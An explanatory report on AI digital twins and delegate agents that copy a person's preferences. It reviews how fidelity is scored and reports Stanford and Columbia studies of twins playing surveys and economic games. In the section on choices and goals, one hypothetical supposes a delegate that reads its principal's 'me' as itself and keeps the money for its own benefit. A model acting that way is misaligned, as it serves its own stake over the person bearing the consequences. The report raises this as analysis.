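# AI digital twins and delegate agents that copy a person's preferences

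## What digital twins and delegate agents are, and how a copy is scored

A digital twin is an AI system that uses data about one real person to answer or choose as that person would. A delegate agent is an AI system that buys, books, bargains or decides on a person's behalf, and that person bears the consequences. Both are usually large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and the same model can do either job. The person a delegate acts for is its principal, and the other party to the deal is the counterparty.

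Engineers used the term "digital twin" before social scientists did, to mean a running computer model of a machine, such as a jet engine. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use it for a language model given rich information about a specific person. They mention the hopes that such twins can stand in for people in surveys and experiments, and that they can negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. A twin that acts on someone's behalf is a delegate.

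For both digital twins and delegate agents, it matters how closely the system reproduces what the particular person would have chosen, and whether it adopts that person's self-interest or uncompromising stance toward others when someone else's money is at stake. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

### One of each, in use in 2026

Jeremy Allaire is the chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value against a currency). He built a twin of himself with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and fed it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it only helped him draft text. He then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now run a matter past the twin before bringing it to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

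Meta is training a clone of Mark Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone and public statements so that its 79,000 employees can ask it questions, according to a Financial Times report cited in Small (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg Can’t Sit Down and Talk to All 79,000 Meta Employees*. IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* reports that Sam Sidhu, who runs Customers Bank, used his digital twin for part of an earnings call.

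None of these accounts includes a measurement of how closely the copy matched the person. Allaire judged his own twin and liked what he read. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, offered his double to students who couldn't get into his office hours, but they wanted to meet him instead. Their preference doesn't show how well the double answered.

Google's personal agent is a delegate. Google announced it in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, and it is now called Tasks and free in six countries. In TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, the reviewer asked it to arrange an oil change and a tire rotation in one visit. The agent found two garages, compared free times with his calendar and made the booking once he approved. It also filled in the form to return a sweater and asked whether to submit it, but he held off. Engadget's *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks*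 reports that Google advises users not to type passwords or payment details into a task and not to schedule sensitive tasks to run while they are offline.

Hobbyists run their own delegates with open-source programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose agent summarizes his email and vacuums chosen rooms. He is adding a module to track when his groceries expire. Such agents usually work from a text file, often named soul.md, in which the user writes how the agent should think, what it should value and what it must not do without asking.

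The two kinds overlap. Mark Thomas, a consultant on the governance of company IT, told IT Brew that he spent five weeks building limits into his own twin. Twins of this sort have "decision rights", which makes them delegates, but decisions above a set threshold go to a human. Thomas also thinks such twins aren't ready to deal directly with clients and employees, though Allaire's already deals with employees.

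*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) uses "delegate" to mean a partial clone of a person that exists for one task and hands back a short record when it ends. In this report the word also covers agents like Google's Tasks, which doesn't imitate anybody but acts for its user and can spend the user's money.

### Choices, goals and manner

Suppose that Ann has $10 to divide with a stranger and keeps $7. What would it take to copy her?

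A system might copy her choice, so that in the same situation it gives the same number. It might copy her goal, the thing she was trying to bring about: most of the money for herself, say, but not so much that she feels mean. Or it might copy her manner toward other people, which is how she goes about getting what she wants. These come apart quickly:

- A twin of Ann succeeds if it predicts 7. No money has to move.
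- A delegate with the instruction to win for Ann keeps all $10 for her. It has followed the instruction and is a poor copy of Ann.
- A delegate that shares her goals keeps $7 for her and leaves the stranger $3.
- A copy that took over her goal in her own words ("most of it for me") and read "me" as itself would keep $7 for itself. Ann would get nothing.

The last case could happen even if the machine has no desire for money, because the word "me" refers to a different person or thing when someone else uses it. The risk depends largely on how the designer words the task. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of 1,052 Americans, asked the model to predict how "this person" answered, which rules out the wrong reading. If a designer instead feeds in first-person statements and then lets the system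 act, it remains unclear whom "me" refers to.

Brunet separates fidelity to a target person from general human-likeness, meaning whether a judge could mistake the system for a human, and from individuality, by which he means a history with stakes of its own. A chatbot can pass for human without resembling any particular person. A copy that kept Ann's $7 for itself would match her answer perfectly, but it would be acting on a stake of its own, which she does not want from a delegate.

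The difference between a choice and a goal matters when the situation changes, for example if Ann gets $20 or the stranger can refuse the split. A system with the right account of Ann's goal can work out what she would do, but one that holds only the fact "Ann kept 7" has no basis for predicting it. This is why a twin that does well on familiar questions may still make a bad delegate.

A person's manner of bargaining can show only in a setting with some back-and-forth, not in a game with a single move. For example, two people might each want $400 for the same model of bicycle. One names the price and waits, while the other invents a rival buyer. They have the same goal, but the second has what might be called an adversarial stance, a readiness to gain at the counterparty's expense by hard bargaining, bluffing or deceit. Brunet groups values and style together as "dispositions", which is reasonable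 for a theory of personality. For agents that bargain, it is more useful to separate them, because a principal may want the $400 without the lie, and a delegate's manner may come from its training rather than from the principal.

### Raw accuracy and what to compare it with

Researchers score a twin by asking it questions the person has already answered and comparing the two sets of answers. They keep the person's answers to those questions out of the twin's data.

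For questions with separate options the simplest score is the share of exact matches, and Park and colleagues use it for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. For questions on a scale, an answer that misses by one point deserves more credit than one that misses by five. Peng and colleagues therefore define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ width of the scale).

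A scale from 1 to 7 has a width of 6. If the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Raw accuracy can look high even when a prediction misses, because random guessing scores well above zero. If people's answers are spread evenly over a 1 to 7 scale and a machine picks numbers at random, the two differ by about 2.3 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.62. Peng and colleagues found that random answers scored 0.629 across the outcomes in their studies. Exact matching is stricter, but random guessing still got 35% of the Stanford survey questions right.

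A twin's score needs to be compared with baselines. The most-common-answer baseline gives everyone whichever answer most people in the sample chose. It needs no AI, and it scored 59.3% in the Stanford study. The demographic baseline uses the same language model as the twin but gives it only facts such as age, sex, race and party. It scored 60.4%, only 1.1 points higher. Any score above the demographic baseline comes from the personal data, so that difference is what should matter to someone paying for a personal twin.

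The upper benchmark for a copy is the person's own test-retest consistency, meaning how often they give the same answer when asked the same question again. People sometimes answer differently because they misread a question, have no settled view, or change their minds. When Park and colleagues repeated their questions two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

Dividing one number by the other gives normalized accuracy:

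normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's own test-retest consistency.

A value of 1 means that the twin matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. The 85% often quoted for interview-based twins is this kind of ratio, not the share of answers they got right. Even the demographic baseline scores 0.76 (60.4 divided by 79.5). In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy next to consistency in the main text and put the ratio in a supplementary table, which seems the better practice.

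Another measure is how much of the gap a twin closes between a demographic baseline, which uses only a few facts about the person, and the person's own consistency. If the baseline is 60%, the person's consistency is 80% and the twin's accuracy is 70%, the normalized accuracy is 0.875, which seems close to complete, but the twin has closed only half the gap.

Test-retest consistency, the denominator of normalized accuracy, depends on the interval between tests. Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with reliability estimates from survey panels whose waves were two years apart, and people were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of 131 shared questions. A longer gap would have lowered the denominator and raised every normalized score. A twin's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency, although people often treat that consistency as a ceiling. Suppose someone says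 yes to a question 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, more or less by mood. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A twin that always says yes, whatever the person's mood, agrees with them 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

### Why accuracy can be high and correlation zero

Accuracy measures how close each twin's answers are to its person's, but not whether the twins reflect differences between people. Researchers measure that with individual-level correlation, which shows whether people who score higher than others on a given question also have twins that score higher. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the twins' scores rise and fall exactly with the people's.

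Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 5 and 4 on a 1 to 7 scale, and their twins answer 4, 5, 4 and 3. Every twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The correlation depends on how far each answer is from its group's average, which is 4 for both groups. These deviations are −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the people and 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the twins. Each person's deviation multiplied by their twin's is 0, so the correlation is 0.

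Other sets of twins for the same four people bring out the contrast.

| | Answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 3, 4, 5, 4 | | |
| Twins in the example | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Twins that are all one point too high | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| The same answer for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.92 | undefined |

The most accurate row uses no information about any individual. A correlation can't be calculated without variation, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Twins that are all one point too high would overestimate the group's average by one point, but they would be very good for identifying who feels most strongly.

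On one question in the Columbia studies, about feeling a lack of control, twins with only demographic facts had an accuracy of 0.892 and a correlation of 0.105. Twins with the full personal data had a barely higher accuracy of 0.907 but a much higher correlation of 0.555.

Correlation can be computed across people for one question, as above, or across questions for one person. A high score is much easier to get the second way, because people have many answers in common, such as trusting their family more than strangers. A twin that reproduces these shared patterns over a hundred questions will correlate strongly with any individual, even if it has no information about them. Correlation across people is therefore the more demanding test of whether a twin copies a particular person. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier Stanford result used correlation across questions, and that this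 is one reason not to compare its higher figure with theirs.

Researchers also use a more direct test of individuation, which is how much a twin matches its own person rather than a typical one. They ask the same model the same questions without any personal data, then check whether the twin's answers are closer to its person's or to this generic model's.

All of these scores compare answers, which limits what they can show about a delegate. In the example of Ann's $10, the delegate that kept everything for her earned her the most money, but its accuracy was only 0.70 because it missed her choice by 3 out of 10. The copy that kept $7 for itself would get a perfect 1.0, because the number is right and the score doesn't depend on who received the money.

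### The economic games

Survey answers have no financial consequences for the person giving them, but choices in an economic game divide real money between the player and others, so these games are the natural place to look for self-interest. The stakes below come from Park and colleagues, who told participants that one game, picked at random, would decide their bonus. For each game, it helps to know what a player who cared only about their own earnings would do.

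Ann's split is a dictator game. One player gets a sum ($5 in the Stanford study) and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A player who wants only to maximize earnings gives nothing.

The ultimatum game, which the Stanford group did not run, adds a veto. One player proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. An earnings-maximizing responder accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who expects one offers the smallest amount possible. Real people often refuse offers they find insulting, so a proposer who wants money has to offer them more.

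In the trust game, the first player has $3 and sends any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player returns as much as they like. In the textbook analysis, the second player maximizes earnings by returning nothing, so the first player, expecting this, sends nothing. But sending money is profitable if second players return more than a third of the tripled amount. In the Stanford sample they returned 47% on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and a first player who wanted to earn the most should have sent all $3. A large transfer from a twin could reflect either generosity or calculation, so it isn't evidence of a trusting nature.

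In the public goods game, four players each start with $4. Money they put into a common pot is doubled and split equally among them, so a player gets back 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. A player who wants to maximize their own earnings therefore contributes nothing. If all four do this, they end with $4 each, but if all four contribute everything, they end with $8 each.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $6 if both cooperate and $4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other gets $2. Defecting pays $2 more whatever the other player does, so a player who wants to maximize their own earnings defects.

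For the games, Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and report the average error, where lower is better. They also measure hyper-rationality, the tendency of twins to choose more like a textbook rational actor than the people they copy. In each game, they compare the twins' average choice with the people's and count the difference only if the twins lean further toward the earnings-maximizing choice. If people in a dictator game keep 70% on average and their twins keep 80%, the excess is 0.10. If the twins keep 60%, the excess is 0, the same as for perfect twins. This measure therefore doesn't detect twins that are too generous. The average gap in either direction, which they also report, does.

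## Twins built from two-hour interviews: the Stanford study of 1,052 people

Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model the transcripts, had it answer surveys and play economic games as each person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

The first version of the study, from 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and produced the often-quoted normalized accuracy of 85%. Brunet notes that twins given only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same scale. For the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt every twin with Claude Opus 5.5 and stopped scoring 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words. On the remaining 150 questions, the GPT-4o interview twins score 0.83. The results below are for the rebuilt twins unless GPT-4o is named.

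### Making the twins

The recruitment firm Bovitz drew participants from an online panel, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party so that the group would roughly match the adult population. But only 2.3% of the group had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35% were Democrats, against a target of 27%. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them also finished the second. Participants earned $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 per round from the games.

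The interviewer was a program with a synthetic voice, and participants knew this. It followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a separate study of how Americans live, which kept the researchers from slanting the questions toward their own tests. The script allows ten minutes for a life story and then covers family, neighborhood, police, voting, race, health, work, debts and savings. GPT-4o read the transcribed answers and either moved on or wrote a follow-up question. It asked about 82 follow-ups per interview on top of 99 scripted questions. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average. In a pilot, twins built from these AI-run interviews predicted survey answers as well as twins built from interviews conducted by people.

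After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, played the economic games for money, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and took part in five published psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Each twin is just a prompt. The researchers put material about the person into Claude Opus 5.5, add up to four questions and tell the model to answer exactly as this person would. They compared five kinds of material:

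- demographics: the person's age, gender, race, party and political ideology;
- a persona, meaning a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger;
- the person's answers to the rest of the General Social Survey and the personality questionnaire;
- the interview transcript;
- the transcript and the survey answers together.

For the General Social Survey, the researchers removed the questions being predicted from the model's input, and for personality they removed every question about the same trait. They also compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and found 27 near-duplicates. With those questions left in, the interview twins' accuracy would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

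Park and colleagues registered their main measures and comparisons before collecting the data. They added the survey-based twins, the fine-tuned models and the measures of distortion later. Three of them founded Simile, a company that builds AI simulations of people, after designing the study and gathering the data.

### Survey answers

The table gives each method's exact-match accuracy on the 150 General Social Survey questions, its normalized accuracy, and the share of the gap between the demographic baseline and people's own consistency that it closes.

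| Method | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | |
| Persona | 59.7% | 0.75 | |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 77% |
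| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

(The study's own normalized values are up to a point higher, probably because the researchers take the ratio person by person before averaging.)

Persona twins, built from a paragraph in the person's own words, did slightly worse than demographic twins. The interview and the long questionnaire each added about nine points, and they overlap only in part. Interview twins scored 4.6 points higher on background and work, while survey twins scored 3.2 points higher on gender, sexuality and family and 2.6 points higher on confidence in institutions.

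Some of the interview's value comes from participants directly stating their survey answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and mark which survey answers they contained. For an average person, the transcript included the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and either the answer or good grounds for inferring it for 41.4%. For example, someone who mentions 17 years on disability almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Coverage was much better for facts and behaviors (70%) than for political attitudes and votes (26%). Even on questions where the transcript contained neither the answer nor good grounds for inferring it, interview twins beat demographic twins by 5 points, and Park and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why.

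The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it. The researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions and tested it on people who were not in the training data. With interviews and surveys, it scored 69.0% before training and 75.2% after. Trained on demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%, so the training helps mainly when the model has personal information beyond demographics.

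This kind of training requires that many other people have already answered the question, and in those cases decision trees, a much older statistical method, do nearly as well. Using survey answers and demographics, they reached 72.6% after training on about 840 other people's answers to each question. With only 200 people's answers they reached 69.8%, about the same as a frontier model given a two-hour interview. The case for prompted twins is therefore strongest on questions that nobody has put to a sample, such as whether Ann would pay $60 more for an earlier flight, and a delegate would usually face questions of this kind. The 72.8% is encouraging for such cases, but it comes from stock questions on familiar topics and may not carry over to flights.

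### Personality, and how much interview is enough

The personality questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each person, Park and colleagues correlated the twin's five trait scores with the person's. The average correlation was 0.73 for twins built from demographics, 0.75 for personas, 0.82 for survey answers, 0.83 for interviews, and 0.86 for survey answers and interviews combined. When people retook the questionnaire, their own two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

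These correlations are calculated across traits within one person, which is the easier test. The demographic twins still got a correlation of 0.73, even though their average error of 0.65 points was the same as for giving everyone the sample's average profile. Across people, trait by trait, the interview twins' correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest. So the interview helps the model tell who is more anxious or more outgoing than others, though much less well than you would think from the headline number. With both sources, the average error fell to 0.47 points, while people's own retest scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30.

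Two hours is probably more than a twin needs. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers from each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey dropped only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the personality correlation from 0.83 to 0.80. A bullet-point summary that kept the facts but not the person's way of talking scored 68.7% and 0.82, so most of the gain comes from the content of people's answers and very little from their wording. The deletion test doesn't prove that a 24-minute interview would be enough, because the remaining 20% still came from a long conversation that covered the person's whole life, and people may open up more in the second hour than in the first ten minutes.

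### The twins as a group

Twins can each be fairly accurate and still misrepresent the group they stand for. Park and colleagues measured how much personal data reduces eight such distortions identified in earlier research. The standard deviation in the first row measures how widely answers spread around their average.

| Distortion | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | People | Share of gap closed |
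|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
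| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in the economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction is 53.5%, and 69% for the fine-tuned model. None of the distortions disappears in the prompted twins.

The correlation between attitudes and ideology matters most for copying an individual. One participant was a Republican who supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. People like him are common, so real attitudes correlate only 0.26 with ideology. Twins' attitudes correlate more strongly with ideology, even with full data, so the twins are likely to get wrong the views on which a person differs from their party.

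The twins exaggerate experimental effects, which is mostly a problem for researchers. In one of the five experiments, people predicted how they would feel about missing a bonus when the decision was fair and when it wasn't. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations for the participants and 2.71 for the most detailed twins. Researchers who used interview twins to plan the four experiments with a clear effect would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, but they would need 21 to 145 to detect the real effects.

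Interview twins are also more consistent than people. When asked the same survey questions a second time, the twins repeated 96% of their answers, while the people repeated 80%. In these data, the twins built from the richest information also agree more with their own person than with a generic respondent or a demographic stereotype, which partly answers two objections by Peng and colleagues.

### The economic games

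The last row of the table didn't improve at all, and the other results from the games are no better.

| Method | Average error | Correlation across games, within a person | Correlation across people, within a game | Hyper-rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 | | | |
| Sample mean for everyone | 0.28 | | | |
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.027 |
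| Survey answers | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| Interview | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.043 |
| Fine-tuned, demographics | 0.25 | | | 0.064 |
| Fine-tuned, interview and survey answers | 0.24 | | | 0.044 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.013 |

No prompted twin clearly beat the sample mean, and the differences in error among the five kinds of material were too small to be meaningful. Switching the interview twins from GPT-4o to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, raised their survey accuracy by almost four points but didn't reduce their error, which was 0.284 with GPT-4o and 0.285 with Opus.

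The correlation within a person fell from 0.56 to 0.45 as the data got richer, and the drop from demographics to the fullest data is statistically significant. This does not by itself show that an interview makes a twin worse, because the correlation mostly depends on knowing which games draw larger amounts from people in general. The correlation across people, which measures how well the twin can tell a generous person from a stingy one, rose from 0.04 to 0.11. That is still close to useless, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people.

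People made the same choice in both rounds only 53% of the time, and the correlation between rounds across people was 0.44. This inconsistency limits how accurate any twin can be, but it doesn't explain the interview twins' low correlation, which is still only 0.19 after a correction for unreliable answers.

### Were the twins more selfish than their originals?

The study's appendix gives average choices for three of the five games, including those of the bare model, which had no information about anyone.

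| Game | People | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | Bare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share of $3 sent | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Public goods game, share of $4 contributed | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 64% | 98% | 70% | 100% |

In the public goods game, the twins were more selfish than the people they copied. People put in $2.96 on average, and the twins built from the most information put in $2.24. Each dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to every player, so a twin that holds back those 72 cents ends up 36 cents richer and leaves each of the three other players 36 cents poorer.

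In the prisoner's dilemma, the twins were less selfish than the real participants. Demographic twins almost always cooperated. Adding personal data lowered the rate to 70%, much closer to the real 64%. This is the only game in which personal data clearly improved the average.

In the trust game, the twins were more cautious than the people they copied. People sent $2.04 on average, while the most detailed twins sent $1.56. At the average return of about $1.41 per dollar sent, the people would end with about $3.84 and their twins with about $3.64.

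The hyper-rationality score limits how much more the twins could have kept, on average, than their originals in the other two games, the dictator game and the second player's choice in the trust game. The score averages the excesses in the five games, so for the richest twins they add up to about 5 × 0.043, or 0.215. The public goods game accounts for 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18 of that, while the first move of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma add nothing because the twins erred in the other direction there. That leaves about 0.035 for these two games together, so on average the twins kept at most a few cents more of each dollar than their originals did. Individual errors were much larger. In the dictator game, the interview twins were off by 19% of the stake, or almost a dollar out of $5.

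"Hyper-rational" isn't a very good description of the twins' behavior. In two of the three games in the table, they chose close to one half, as the bare model does. That looks greedy when people give 74% and timid when the profitable move is to send everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bare model always cooperates, and only the personal data pulled the twins away from that. The twins' choices also varied much less than people's, with about 55% of the spread for the twins with the richest data and 26% for the demographic ones. When a twin keeps too much, it has mostly fallen back on the model's habits rather than picked up its person's greed, so someone who gives everything away and someone who keeps everything will both get a twin somewhere in the middle.

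Fine-tuning changed the direction of the error. The model trained on interviews and surveys sent 90% of the stake in the trust game and contributed 90% in the public goods game, far more than people did. Park and colleagues describe this as a shift to over-contribution. Its hyper-rationality score nevertheless stayed at 0.044, because it sent 0.90 in the trust game where people sent 0.68, and that excess of 0.22 toward the most profitable choice, divided by five games, is 0.044. The prompted twins got almost the same score by contributing too little to the common pot, so the score is a poor guide to how a delegate would treat other people.

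The fine-tuned model also had the lowest error, 0.24, which it achieved by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The version trained on demographics gave everyone the same answer in all five games and had an error of 0.25. These best-scoring methods had learned almost nothing about individuals. They beat the sample mean because the single guess with the smallest average error is the median, which differs from the mean when many people choose an extreme, such as sending all their money.

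### Why an interview doesn't reveal how someone will play

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews record how people see themselves and which values they profess, which may not show what they do when money or reputation is at stake. They cite earlier research in which the prospect of a good reputation raised generosity more among self-interested people than among those who already cared about others. Two people who describe themselves as equally kind might therefore differ in how generous they are when nobody is watching. The bonus games paired strangers at random after they had made their choices, so players had little reputation to gain.

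This is plausible, but the study's data also support a simpler explanation, that the interviews hardly touch the subject. In the 200 transcripts that Claude Opus 5.5 labeled, nobody said how they would play any of the games, and the model found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases (1% for the prisoner's dilemma). The script includes a question about covering a $400 emergency, but none about splitting money with a stranger. And if the twins' choices had simply reflected people's flattering descriptions of themselves, we would expect the twins to be kinder than the originals in every game. In the public goods game they contributed less than the originals, and interview twins contributed slightly less than demographic ones.

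The remedy that Park and colleagues propose is to add a measure of social value orientation, which is how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Researchers measure it with hypothetical choices between ways of allocating money. Suppose that Ann can pick one of these:

- $8 for her and $8 for a stranger;
- $10 for her and $4 for the stranger;
- $8 for her and nothing for the stranger.

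Someone who cares about both people takes the equal split, someone who cares only about their own money takes the $10, and someone who wants to come out ahead of the other person takes the last option, even though it earns them less than $10. This last attitude is close to adversarial, and people seem unlikely to volunteer it in an interview.

Suppose Ann values an outcome at her own dollars plus *a* times the stranger's. She prefers the equal split to the $10 if 8 + 8*a* is greater than 10 + 4*a*, which means that *a* is above 0.5. We can use the same *a* to predict choices in the Stanford games. In the public goods game, a dollar contributed costs the giver 50 cents and brings the three others $1.50 in total, so contributing is worth it if *a* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth it if *a* is above 0.5, whatever the other player does. In the trust game, sending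 money also depends on how much the sender expects to get back, which *a* doesn't measure, so *a* will probably help least there.

The formula is crude, since it implies that Ann would either keep all of a $10 stake or give it all away, when in fact she keeps $7. But it shows why a few such questions might improve a twin more than another hour of life story.

Adding only the allocation measure would not settle which explanation is right, because its choices are hypothetical and therefore still a kind of self-report. A better experiment would build three sets of twins: one given answers to new interview questions about sharing money with strangers, one given the hypothetical allocations, and one given a record of real choices with money at stake. If all three additions helped equally, the interviews had simply not covered the topic. If only the real choices helped, people's words and conduct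 do differ, as Park and colleagues suspect. The experiment should measure the correlation across people within each game, which is now 0.11 for the twins, compared with 0.44 when people repeat the games themselves. It would have to exclude the dictator game because the allocation questions are nearly the same game, the same reason the researchers dropped the 27 survey questions. To test the part about reputation, the same people would have to play both anonymously and under their own names.

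There is some evidence that real choices would help. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, built agents from human data on a few "seed" games and had them predict people's first plays in a random sample of 1,500 new games. On average, the agents predicted better than game-theoretic equilibria, a standard model of how many steps ahead people reason, and the same kind of agent without the human data. However, that result is about how a group of people plays, and a twin has to predict what one person will do.

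The Stanford data already allow a version of this for individuals. Each participant made five choices with money at stake, so the researchers could give each twin four of its participant's choices and ask it to predict the fifth.

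## Twins built from 500 survey answers: the Columbia studies

Peng and colleagues point out that the data behind the Stanford twins aren't public, so outsiders can't rebuild the twins and check them. By contrast, a group based at Columbia University paid about 2,000 people to fill in long questionnaires, published the answers, and later invited the same people back for new studies. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the data set and a first test of twins built from it, which went fairly well. The twins did much worse in the new studies, which Peng and colleagues ran with many of the same researchers.

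### The data set

Toubia and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Beginning in late January 2025, 2,509 people finished the first of four waves of questions, and 2,058 finished all four about a month later. On average they spent 2 hours and 25 minutes on it in total, and each earned $37. They answered 500 questions:

- 14 on demographics, including religion, income and household size;
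- 279 from 19 personality tests, on traits such as anxiety, empathy and the wish to be unusual;
- 85 on cognitive ability, including logic, numeracy and financial knowledge;
- 34 on economic preferences, such as patience, taste for risk and how to split money with another person;
- 48 from 16 well-known experiments on errors of judgment;
- 40 on whether they would buy a given grocery or household product at a given price.

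The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions in the last two groups, the judgment experiments and the purchases. These questions served as the test, and the twin saw only the person's other answers. The researchers counted the judgment experiments as 16 tasks and the purchases as one, then averaged over the 17 tasks.

Twins running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 71.7%, random guessing scored 59.2%, and people repeating their own answers scored 81.7%. Dividing the twins' score by the people's gives a normalized accuracy of 0.88, close to the Stanford figure. But the twins closed only 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. Toubia and colleagues also didn't run a demographic baseline, so their result doesn't show how much the hundreds of personal answers added.

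They also tried other models, other file formats, instructions to reason step by step, and fine-tuning on 500 participants. Every version scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

### Nineteen new studies

Many of the held-out questions came from famous experiments that are probably in a language model's training data, which weakened them as a test. For the follow-up, Peng and colleagues designed 19 studies with much new material, on topics such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods, online privacy, news sharing and political donations. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They gave each person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1, the same questions along with the person's whole record, about 128,000 characters of questions and answers.

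| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference well within chance. It did improve the correlation, which was above zero for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between people's height and their intelligence. (The model that knew nothing about anyone gets 0.080 because some studies showed different people different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

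The twins were not much better as a group. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so the whole population of twins estimates that average about as well as ten real people would.

### How an accuracy of 0.75 fits with a correlation of 0.20

The example of the four people and their twins showed that accuracy can be high when correlation is zero. A little algebra shows how little a correlation of 0.2 can add to accuracy. Take the spread of people's answers (their standard deviation) as the unit. Let *s* be the spread of the twins' answers, *r* the correlation between twins and people, and *d* the gap between the two averages. Then

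average squared error = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs* + *d*².

Accuracy depends on absolute errors rather than squared ones, but the two usually rise and fall together. Suppose the twins get the average right, so that *d* is 0, and that *r* is 0.2. If every twin gives the average human answer, *s* is 0 and the squared error is 1. If the twins' answers vary as widely as people's do, *s* is 1 and the error is 1.6. The error is smallest when *s* equals *r*, and even then it is 0.96.

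At a correlation of 0.2, information about each individual can reduce the squared error by at most 4%. Nearly all of the 0.748 comes from predicting roughly where on the scale people tend to answer, which the model can do without any personal data.

Peng and colleagues want future twins' answers to vary as much as people's, but under the formula this target can conflict with accuracy. When *s* is 1, the error is 2 − 2*r*, which is below 1 only if *r* is above 0.5. Widening the spread before improving the correlation will make the twins less accurate.

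### Five distortions

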